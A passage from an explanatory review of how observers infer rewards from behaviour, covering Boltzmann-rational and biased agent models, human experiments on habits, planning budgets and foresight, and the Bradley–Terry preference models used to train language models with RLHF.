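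Each agent came in two versions. One always took the action it thought best, and the other chose actions using a softmax over its own, possibly mistaken, Q-values. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

The observer modeled the agent with a neural network designed to imitate planning. Shah and colleagues trained the network on optimal agents, on Boltzmann-rational agents, or on 7,000 policies of the actual agent in tasks whose rewards the observer knew. The table gives the average score over ten runs.

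| Agent | No noise, assumed optimal | No noise, assumed Boltzmann | No noise, learned | Noisy, assumed optimal | Noisy, assumed Boltzmann | Noisy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
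| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 |

Of the two standard assumptions, optimality did better than Boltzmann rationality for all six agents without noise, by 12 points on average, and worse for all six noisy agents, by 37 points on average. An observer who doesn't know whether an agent is noisy would therefore do better to assume Boltzmann rationality, at least if noisy agents are as common as they were here.

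Without noise, the biases did surprisingly little harm. The observer that assumed optimality scored between 82.8% and 88.0% on the biased agents, against 87.3% on the unbiased one. Shah and colleagues suggest this observer only needed to see where the agent ended up. Even if the agent took a poor route to the best square, a plan to go there and stay would still collect nearly all the reward. Their score is therefore little affected by a bias that changes the agent's route but not its destination.

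The effect of a systematic error is clearer for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 77.3% and 74.5% on them, compared with 90.7% on the unbiased noisy agent. The learned planner scored over 98%, so their behaviour contained information that the Boltzmann observer did not use.

This method needed the planner to stay the same across tasks and the rewards to be known in most of them. Shah and colleagues also tried a method that did not need any known rewards. It first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent. This scored 86.4% on average across the twelve agents. Without the initial training, it scored 2.6%, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

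That failed version was still better at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards, and checked how often each method predicted the unbiased, noiseless agent's next action. The version without the optimal start was right 72.4% of the time, although the reward it had inferred was nearly worthless. The version with the optimal start was right 63.6% of the time, and its reward scored 88.5% for this agent. A third method, which used an exact planning calculation instead of a network, predicted only 25.7% of the actions, but its reward scored 98.1%. Ranking the three methods by prediction therefore reverses their ranking by reward, although the prediction scores are hard to interpret because gridworlds often have several equally good actions.

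The exact calculation also helps show which errors come from the network and which come from the assumption. When the agent was optimal, replacing the network with the exact calculation raised the score by 11 points. Learning the planner gained less than that over the better of the two standard assumptions for every agent except the noisy discounters. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7% for the unbiased noisy agent, so the network did not cause the sharp drop in score for that agent.

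In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without the network planner, using examples in which the reward was known. It came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, so the difficulty Shah and colleagues had was largely due to their method. But the approach requires new agents to behave like those in the training examples, and applying it to people would require collecting examples in which their true reward is known.

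### Mistakes in the plan

Under softmax noise, each mistake is independent of the others. Suppose an agent walks five steps the wrong way because it overlooked a locked door. If it had an independent 10% chance of a wrong step each time, the observer would see five wrong steps in a row once in 100,000 attempts, compared with once in ten if it had a 10% chance of adopting a bad plan and following it. An observer who assumes independent mistakes will therefore look for a goal that makes the five steps correct.

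Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the noise as part of the agent's planning. The agent searches a limited number of future states (38 on average), heads for the most promising one it finds, and plans again from there. The observer keeps a set of possible goals and partial plans, and drops those that don't match the agent's actions.

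In one maze, an agent's goal is a blue gem, but it needs more keys than it has. It walks past two keys and uses its only key on the first door, so it can never reach the gem. The observer model that allowed for partial plans identified the blue gem as the goal. The Boltzmann observer gave the highest probability to the red gem, partly because discounting made it favour goals quicker to reach, and it could not update its estimate once every gem was out of reach.

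The overall results are less favourable to the new model. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of a suboptimal path. The plan-length observer assumes that the probability of an agent following a whole plan falls exponentially with the plan's extra length.

| Task | Possible goals | Partial planning | Boltzmann | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
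| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67% | 79% | 100% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 70% | 75% | 83% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The partial-planning model generated these paths, so it should have had an advantage, yet the plan-length observer beat it in all four tasks and the Boltzmann observer in three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did give the Boltzmann observer an unfair advantage by letting it see which states the agents would visit when it computed the values of those states. Without that help, its calculations did not finish in the larger tasks, and in the maze it did no better than guessing. These failures came from the difficulty of computing optimal values for every goal in advance, not from a fault in the softmax as a description of the agent.

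The partial-planning observer was usually more confident in the right goal than the Boltzmann observer. In the spelling task, it gave the true goal an average probability of 96%, compared with 45% for the Boltzmann observer. It also needed as little as a thirtieth of the plan-length observer's computation at each step. Its advantage should be greatest when agents can fail irreversibly, which most of the tasks didn't allow. As in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, a rough model is often enough to identify the destination of an agent that eventually gets there.

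The opposite test applied the partial-planning observer to agents that made Boltzmann errors. The observer's model of planning mistakes is realistic, but it did not fit these agents because their mistakes occurred when they acted. In the maze, the observer's accuracy was 58%, compared with 73% for agents that matched its model.

### When a bias reveals more than optimal behaviour

Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of biases by changing the equation that defines optimal values, one part at a time. Depending on the change, an agent overestimated its control over events, was too optimistic or pessimistic, weighted losses more than gains, cared mostly about the best moment of an experience, or discounted the future in one of several wrong ways. Another agent chose actions by a softmax, but differed slightly from the Boltzmann-rational agent because it accounted for the noise in its own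 later choices when it valued the future.

The agents acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The observer inferred which of 64 possible rewards was the true one, updating its beliefs exactly. Chan and colleagues measured the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. An observer that starts with evenly spread beliefs and learns nothing has a log loss of log 64, or about 4.16.

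When the observer knew the agent's bias, every type of bias except the one about losses and gains led, at some strength, to a lower log loss than optimal behaviour did. With 30 steps of behaviour, a certain level of optimism was the most informative, followed by a misjudgement of control and then softmax noise with β = 10.

Some biases, like softmax noise, can make behaviour more informative about an agent's reward because they make it depend on differences between rewards that an optimal agent ignores. In one of Chan and colleagues' gridworlds, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole and a smaller reward of 1 or 0 lies nearby. An optimal agent goes for the 4 either way. A myopic agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only when it is 1, so an observer can infer from its behaviour whether that reward is 1 or 0.

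Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation in which a car merges between two others. The reward gave one of four possible weights to keeping up speed. The car planned three, five or seven steps ahead, and the observer knew how many.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

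The most far-sighted driver's log loss was close to 1.386, the value that guessing among the four weights would give. It revealed almost nothing about its reward because it merged in much the same way whatever that reward was. The short-sighted drivers, by contrast, left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. The similarity scores come from a second method, which estimates a single best reward for one fixed speed weight. A score of 1 means that the rewards point in exactly the same direction.

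The same bias misleads an observer who doesn't know about it. In the gridworld, an agent that sees only four steps ahead heads for the nearby reward because it never considers the distant one. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. An observer who assumed exact optimality would also underestimate the distant reward, since both models treat the agent's most frequent action as its best. Allowing for noise helps when the agent's mistakes scatter around the best action, but it can't correct a bias that makes the agent usually choose a worse one.

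In the random environments, the loss from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality was much larger than the differences between the biases. It was sometimes so large that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. Overconfidence may explain part of this loss, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in this comparison. An observer that could choose β well would never do worse than keeping its initial beliefs, because it could set β to 0 and learn nothing from the behaviour. But choosing β well requires some cases in which the true reward is known.

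An approximate account of the bias often helped. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did observers who mistook a myopic agent's short planning horizon for overly heavy discounting, or the reverse. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that reward estimates improved steadily as the model of the player became more accurate. In both cases, though, the researchers knew which changes to the model were improvements.

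### Drivers who overlook the ice

In these studies, the agents usually knew what was around them, even when they planned badly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who plan well but ignore some of the objects around them. At the start of a trip, a driver chooses which objects to attend to, weighing the value of the resulting plan against the number of objects chosen. Habit also affects the choice, so a driver from a warm region may tend to ignore ice. The driver then acts optimally for a world that contains only the chosen objects.

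The first tests used a small grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no reward or penalty, but a car on it slips to one side 40% of the time. Suppose an ice patch has a parked car on one side, slips are equally likely in both directions, and going around the patch reduces the reward by 2. Crossing the ice then carries a 20% chance of losing 200 points, including the 100 for the missed goal, so the expected loss is 40. If a driver is indifferent between crossing and going around, an observer who assumes full attention would infer that the driver gets a bonus of 38 from the ice.

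Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a standard observer model could explain a driver in this way. They gave the model the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones, and adjust the softmax noise, the rate of random actions and the discount factor. They then fitted these parameters to 100 trips by a driver with a habit of ignoring ice. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first, avoided the second, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

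In the older studies, the wrong model usually returned a false reward with no warning. Here, however, an invented liking for ice could not reproduce the behaviour, so an observer who checked the fit could have noticed that something was wrong. This check depends on limiting which rewards the observer can infer, because an observer who could assign a separate reward to every state and action could fit any policy that uses every action.

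The correct model could also recover the drivers' habits. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues estimated the tendencies to notice ice and cones well, but the tendency to notice parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car lowers the reward so much that drivers attended to the relevant parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving revealed little about this tendency. The researchers then used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, with a trained driving program controlling the main car. Twelve minutes of driving were enough to estimate three habits of attention for each of 215 simulated drivers.

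In these tests the observer already knew the reward and had to infer only the driver's attention. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring reward and attention together to future work. An observer inferring both would have to decide whether a driver on the ice had failed to see it or was willing to drive on it.

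## Experiments with people: which models predict human behaviour

Simulated agents have whatever limits researchers give them. To find out which limits people have, researchers compare how well different models predict human behaviour. The result depends heavily on which models they compare.

Researchers often score models by average log loss, calculated here from the probability a model gave to each action a person took. Exact optimality gives every mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake makes its loss infinite, and even random guessing scores better. If a noisy model beats exact optimality on this score, we learn only that people sometimes make mistakes.

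A fairer alternative to the softmax is an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes slips and picks at random. Suppose an experimenter knows that three options are worth 0, −1.25 and −1.95, and sees a person take them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. With slips on 45% of choices, the alternative model predicts 70%, 15% and 15%. Its log loss is 0.819, compared with 0.802 for a softmax with β = 1 and 1.099 for random guessing. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing comes from knowing which option is best and how often the person takes it. The softmax also predicts that worse mistakes are rarer, but this is hard to test with little data. A hundred choices in these proportions would favour the softmax by a likelihood ratio of about 5, and a thousand by about 24 million.

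Accuracy, the share of actions a model predicts correctly, can't test that claim. The exact-optimality, random-slip and Boltzmann-rational models all give the same action the highest probability, so each would predict 70% of this person's choices correctly. A model becomes more accurate only if a different action becomes its most likely one, as might happen if it allows for habits or short-sighted planning.

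### Whether people count similar options separately

The softmax treats a red bus and a blue bus as two separate options. Movement makes this problem worse, because a person can reach a cup along countless paths that are almost the same. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people count such paths separately. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Everyone saw a map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. For 40 people, the map had one path around the left and one equally short path around the right, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 had two more paths on the right, as short as the first.

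The share going left should fall to 23% if people count every path separately, but stay at 47.5% if they treat the three right-hand paths as one option. The observed share was 41%, which Bobu and colleagues report is significantly different from 23% but not from 47.5%.

Their test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the softmax prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The best estimate is that people treated the three paths as 1.3 options, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 3.3.

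Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides each path's weight by how much it resembles the available paths:

p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other path)

The sum includes the path itself. The similarity s is highest when two paths have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge, so three identical paths together get the weight of one. The observer must choose which features determine similarity.

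This also changes what an observer infers. Suppose there is one path on the left and three identical ones on the right. Before seeing the person choose, the observer considers two reward functions equally likely. The first gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the second gives the reverse. If the person goes left, LESS makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second, and the softmax makes it 4.4 times as likely. If the person goes right, LESS makes the second 2.7 times as likely as the first, but the softmax makes it only 1.7 times as likely. If people follow LESS, an observer who uses the softmax infers too much when the person takes the left path, which has no similar alternatives, and too little when the person takes one of the right paths, which are alike.

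The opposite can happen too. The number of paths like the chosen one scales its probability by the same factor under both rewards, so it cancels when the observer compares them. Crowding affects the comparison only through the sum that normalises the probabilities. Suppose we add a single path through the middle, and one candidate reward gives 1 for either side and 0 for the middle, while the other gives the reverse. If the person goes left, this favours the first reward by a factor of 2.0 under LESS but only 1.5 under the softmax. The softmax factor is lower because, under the first reward, the softmax assigns more probability to going right, where there are more good paths.

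In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated people followed that model. So the advantage of LESS depends on whether real people follow it, and the evidence for that is the study of path choices.

They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, with instructions such as keeping it away from a laptop. An observer can't list every movement the arm could make, so it compares a demonstration with a random sample of movements. Ideally, the inferred reward should not depend much on the sample. With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the softmax when the sample contained 10, 30 or 100 movements, but not when it contained 300 or 1,000. When the observer pooled all 12 demonstrations and used a small sample, the softmax was more consistent. We can't tell from either result which inferred reward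 was closer to the truth, since a method that ignored the demonstrations would be perfectly consistent.

### Mistakes that people repeat

People's habits also conflict with the softmax's assumption that mistakes are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who has walked to work by the longer route A for four days. An observer who knows the person wants the shortest route and models their choices with a softmax makes the same prediction for the fifth day as for the first.

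In their model, a person instead chooses a whole policy and sticks to it. The probability of a policy π is

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The observer starts with a distribution over all possible policies and updates it after every action. Before considering rewards, the distribution already favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

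Suppose the shorter route B is worth 1 more per day than route A, β is 1, and J is the average reward for one day. A softmax observer gives route A a 27% chance every day. With the setting Laidlaw and Dragan use for consistency, their model gives route A a 33% chance on the first day, 79% after one day on route A, and 95% after four days.

The difference is just as large when the observer has to infer the reward. Suppose the observer knows that one route is worth 1 more than the other, but not which. After seeing the person take route A for four days, a softmax observer considers it 55 times as likely that A is the better route. An observer using the policy distribution considers it only 2.5 times as likely, and more days on A can never raise this above 2.7. The softmax observer becomes far too confident because it counts each day of a habit as a new decision, when the person decided only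 once.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, a Boltzmann-rational model with the correct reward predicted people's actions no better than chance, and so did a near-optimal policy trained by playing with copies of itself. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's play, although its only human data were the player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes.

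This study comes closer than the others to a fair comparison of near-optimal and softmax behaviour, and neither model did best. But both were at a disadvantage, because the best action in a cooperative game depends on what the partner will do, and a policy trained with a copy of itself may rely on conventions that people don't share. The policy distribution also learned from the player's earlier actions, which the ordinary softmax could not do. The main comparison did not include a model that adapted to each player without using the reward, so it doesn't show how much of the policy distribution's success came from weighting policies by their reward.

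In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the method that was worst at predicting actions inferred the best reward. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't infer the right reward from that behaviour either. Their argument holds better for repeated mistakes, which the model can explain only as preferences. They leave tests of reward inference to future work.

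### Hard decisions and limited planning

People may also choose more carefully in some situations than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so the amount of noise depends on the state. This makes the model more flexible while keeping it easy to compute.

An observer can infer only the reward multiplied by β from behaviour, so if β can take any value in each state, the observer can no longer compare how much different decisions matter. Even with this flexibility, the best action remains the most likely one in every state as long as β is positive, so the model can't represent a mistake that a person makes most of the time.

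A person can make such a mistake when the best action is hard to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to reach, but settles for the blue star when finding the orange one requires a long search. If the rewards and the lengths of the best routes are the same in both cases, a softmax over the stars' true values predicts the same choice.

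Their model assumes that the agent runs a search for b steps and then acts on the best values it has found. The observer doesn't know b, so it averages over the possibilities:

p(a|s) = Σ p(b) · π(a|s, b)

Jacob and colleagues use searches that can stop at any time with a usable answer. A single run up to the largest b therefore gives the prediction for every smaller b, which is faster than running a separate search for each.

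In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the method's own planning model had generated those actions, so the result is not evidence about people. The first human test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour and another picks it out from three. Here b was the number of times each player reasoned about the other's reasoning. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, their model identified the right colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, their model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann model 83.5%. A listener that took every description literally scored 83.3%.

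The inferred budgets still varied sensibly with skill. The weakest pairs appeared to describe colours literally, and stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the words. The Boltzmann model's noise parameter didn't vary with skill as meaningfully. Two models can therefore predict people equally well but explain their behaviour differently.

In chess, the budget b was the number of positions the player's search examined. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about six million moves and estimated budgets from a smaller set of about 75,000. Imitating human moves without any search predicted 42.1% of them. Adding a search of fixed length raised this to 43.6%, and inferring a different budget for each level of player raised it to 44.2%. The comparison was with another search model rather than a Boltzmann model. That model adjusted how strongly the player relied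 on the search instead of how long it lasted, and it predicted 43.8% of moves, only 0.4 percentage points fewer.

The budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. The effect of extra time is better explained by noise from the effort of thinking than by noise from hidden tastes. However, players may choose the game format that suits them, so those in slow games may differ in other ways from those in fast ones.

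Other studies find that people plan only a limited distance ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Quentin Huys and colleagues found that models with a short planning horizon explained people's choices better than a model that planned to the end, and that large losses could make people stop considering a line of action. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found that time pressure could make people plan less deeply. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that people plan more deeply in a game as they become more expert.

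The largest test of a short horizon comes from the Google Maps project by Matt Barnes and colleagues, who fitted a reward with 360 million parameters, according to Rawat and Rust. Kim and colleagues report that a ten-step horizon that moves forward with the traveller predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one. This shows that predicting routes doesn't require planning the whole journey in full detail. It doesn't show that travellers think only ten steps ahead, because to reach a distant destination they still need some idea of which of the places ten steps away is closest to it.

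### Foresight that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues let the planning horizon change from moment to moment. They used recordings of two computer games. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a series of roads within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway, overtaking as many cars as they could. Each game had five possible actions, including doing nothing.

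For each player, the method learns one reward and four policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. The numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrian and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for the driver, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds of driving. Once the reward and policies are fixed, a separate network learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation:

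π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) · π_h(a|s)

where h is the number of steps. The standard method for comparison was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a maximum causal entropy agent that plans without a fixed horizon. The table shows how well each model predicted play on maps and traffic scenarios that Kim and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Highway accuracy | Pedestrian log loss | Highway log loss |
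|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.549 | 0.629 | 15.67 | 4.42 |
| One fixed horizon | 0.610 | 0.654 | 2.11 | 2.68 |
| Weights fixed in each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| Weights depend on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Imitation without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

In the pedestrian game, a single short horizon accounts for 6.1 of the 9.8 points gained over the standard method, and letting the weights change within an episode accounts for 3.0. In the highway game, a single horizon accounts for 2.5 of the 8.9 points, and letting the weights change accounts for 4.3.

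The highway figure probably overstates the value of changing the weights. The model in the third row keeps the weights it takes from the first moment of an episode, which is a poor way to choose fixed weights. Kim and colleagues also fitted one constant set of weights to all of a player's training episodes. In the training run for which they give every comparison, the first-moment weights scored 0.674, the constant set 0.694 and the changing weights 0.720. Changing the weights therefore improved the score by 0.026 over the constant set, compared with 0.046 over the first-moment weights.

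The differences in log loss are much larger, but they bring back the unfair comparison with exact optimality. Guessing evenly among five actions has a log loss of 1.61. The standard method does far worse than that in both games because it gives almost no probability to many of the actions people took. If we keep the action it predicts in each situation and add random slips at a rate that matches its accuracy, its log loss falls from 15.67 to 1.31 in the pedestrian game and from 4.42 to 1.17 in the highway game, which is better than the new method's reported scores. The same correction brings the new method to 1.14 and 0.99, so state-dependent foresight still predicts people better, but by less than 0.2 in each game.

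Highway drivers did nothing on 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicts doing nothing would have an accuracy of 0.794. That equals the imitation model's accuracy and beats every model with a reward. A model that ignores the road and predicts each action with its overall frequency would have a log loss of about 0.77. Accuracy is a better measure in the pedestrian game. The most common action there, moving up, made up only about 41% of steps, so an accuracy of 0.647 requires the model to predict when people move and when they wait.

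It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from foresight. The network that sets the weights learns directly from people's actions, which adds some imitation to the method. A mixture of four policies is also more flexible than a single policy. Mixing four policies with the same horizon would show how much of the gain comes from using different horizons.

The horizons are not strict limits either, because the planner uses a learned estimate of the rewards beyond them. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were perfect, the planner would evaluate actions the same way whatever its horizon. The policies differ because the estimate is imperfect and a planner with a shorter horizon relies on it sooner. A person with an inferred horizon of two steps may therefore care about what happens later but judge it only roughly.

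Kim and colleagues checked the inferred horizons against questionnaires. In the pedestrian game, players whose horizons varied more tended to report less anxiety (correlation −0.30). After accounting for players' scores in the game, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. A correlation of similar size also appeared in simulations where the horizon didn't depend on the situation, so the one found in players may reflect which horizons they used overall. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their horizon more when another car was near (correlation 0.42 after accounting for score), but retraining the model changed which drivers appeared to shift their horizons most.

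### A better prediction with nearly the same reward

If the standard method had misread short-sightedness as a preference, correcting its model of planning should have changed the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the two methods inferred for every action in the situations each player had encountered. The average correlation between the two sets of rewards was about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 on the highway.

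These numbers should be compared with how much the rewards change when the same method is trained twice. In the pedestrian game, the rewards from two runs of the new method had a correlation of about 0.80, and those from two runs of the standard method about 0.85. On the highway, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.83. So changing the assumption about foresight changed the reward only a little more than retraining did in the pedestrian game, and no more than retraining did on the highway. Nearly all of the improvement in prediction came from how the model turned the reward into actions.

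This could mean that the standard reward was already about right, even though the standard method assumes an unrealistic planner, or that both methods share the same errors. Both use the same kind of reward network, assume similar noise, and receive the game's own reward or penalty at the end of an episode during training. The correlations also compare the rewards without removing potential shaping, so they don't directly measure whether the rewards rank policies in the same order. Kim and colleagues don't treat their reward as the players' true one and don't use it in environments that work differently.

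The pedestrian game awards points for moving forward, which allows a partial check of the inferred rewards. Kim and colleagues divided the game's situations into ten types by whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. Both inferred rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although the players waited more often than they moved in six. Neither method therefore inferred a dislike of moving forward from players waiting for cars to pass. But this check covers only one preference and doesn't test the size of any trade-off, such as how much delay a player would accept to avoid a collision.

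The other studies built the known goal into their models. Laidlaw and Dragan gave their models the score in Overcooked and predicted behaviour from it, and Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win. Such experiments can show that a behavioural model is wrong about people, but they don't test reward inference. Testing that requires hiding the goal from the observer, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad.

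Even then, the official goal may not be all that a person cares about. Bobu and colleagues told people to take a short path and avoid the obstacle, but those who went right favoured one of three equally short paths. In the highway game, 72% of runs ended in a collision. A collision loses the player 200 points and ends the run, while driving at top speed earns 144 points per second. The players may have misjudged the danger, decided the points were worth the risk, or enjoyed driving fast in a game where nobody gets hurt. An observer can't tell which from the scoring rules, and only the last would mean that the score leaves out something the players wanted.

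## Preference comparisons used to train language models

Developers of language models usually infer a reward from people's comparisons instead of their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a neural network, called the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

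Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) is the reward of answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model for a single choice between two options. The softmax probability of choosing A is exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr(A)) gives the formula above. Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

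If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, then β(r(A) − r(B)) is log 3, or 1.10. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore identify the reward differences between answers to the same prompt, up to scale, as long as chains of comparisons connect the answers. They don't determine whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. If 75 out of 100 votes go to A, they rule out a reward of zero for every answer, because that reward predicts an even split and 75 is five standard errors away from it.

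If annotators always agreed, we could not tell from their comparisons how much better one outcome is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Without noise, people who compare the outcomes prefer winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. With β = 0.1, people would prefer winning to safety 71% of the time for a prize of 9 and 75% for a prize of 11, so with enough comparisons we could tell which prize was on offer.

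### What three answers can test

If 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula these odds multiply, which implies that annotators prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

If the noise were normally distributed instead, annotators would prefer A to C 91% of the time, which would be very hard to tell from 90%. Annotators who always know which answer is better but pick at random half the time would prefer A to C only 75% of the time.

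*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists weaker conditions that a model might satisfy. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time, while weak stochastic transitivity requires only 50%. Researchers have reported choices that violate even the weak condition since Amos Tversky's work in 1969. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) notes that failing to find a violation is not evidence that the condition holds, and gives a test that can confirm it. If each pair is compared 100 times and the first two results are 75 wins each, A would need to beat C at least 61 times to pass the test at the 5% level.

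The largest test of the 90% rule uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of these votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. For models from different labs, the slope between the two sets of log-odds was 0.99, almost exactly the 1 that the rule predicts.

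For related models, people's votes were more one-sided than the rule predicts. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the rule predicted 60.3%. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of the same model, 1.26 times between sizes of the same model, and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab. Ties are more common between related models, and counting every tie lowers the 1.37 to 1.21.

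Shared errors could explain this pattern. If an annotator misjudges two near-copies in the same way, the errors cancel when the annotator compares them, so the choice is less noisy. A factor of 1.37 would correspond to a correlation of 0.47 between the errors, if errors about unrelated models are independent.

Arena scores average over many prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to one prompt, so the result may not carry over to RLHF. It could matter there because RLHF often compares two answers from the same model, which are near-copies. In an older set of human judgements about summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found log-odds 1.17 times as large as predicted for such pairs, though the effect didn't appear in the training portion of the data alone. If the effect is real, a reward model with one β for all pairs will exaggerate the differences between answers from the same model.

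*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also finds that Arena votes depart from the rule by more than chance, and proposes limited attention as a cause. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one contains an error few annotators notice. Bakshi and colleagues object that limited attention should make near-copies look closer than they are, whereas the votes separate them more sharply. Limited attention could still explain other departures.

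Such departures can reverse a ranking even if most annotators prefer the better answer in every pair. In a version of Xing's example, A is the best answer and C the worst. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.99 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. Without the comparisons between A and C, it would rank A first.

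Replacing annotators with language models doesn't avoid the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested models' choices for strong stochastic transitivity and rejected it in nearly all cases. When asked whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

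### Setting β for each kind of feedback

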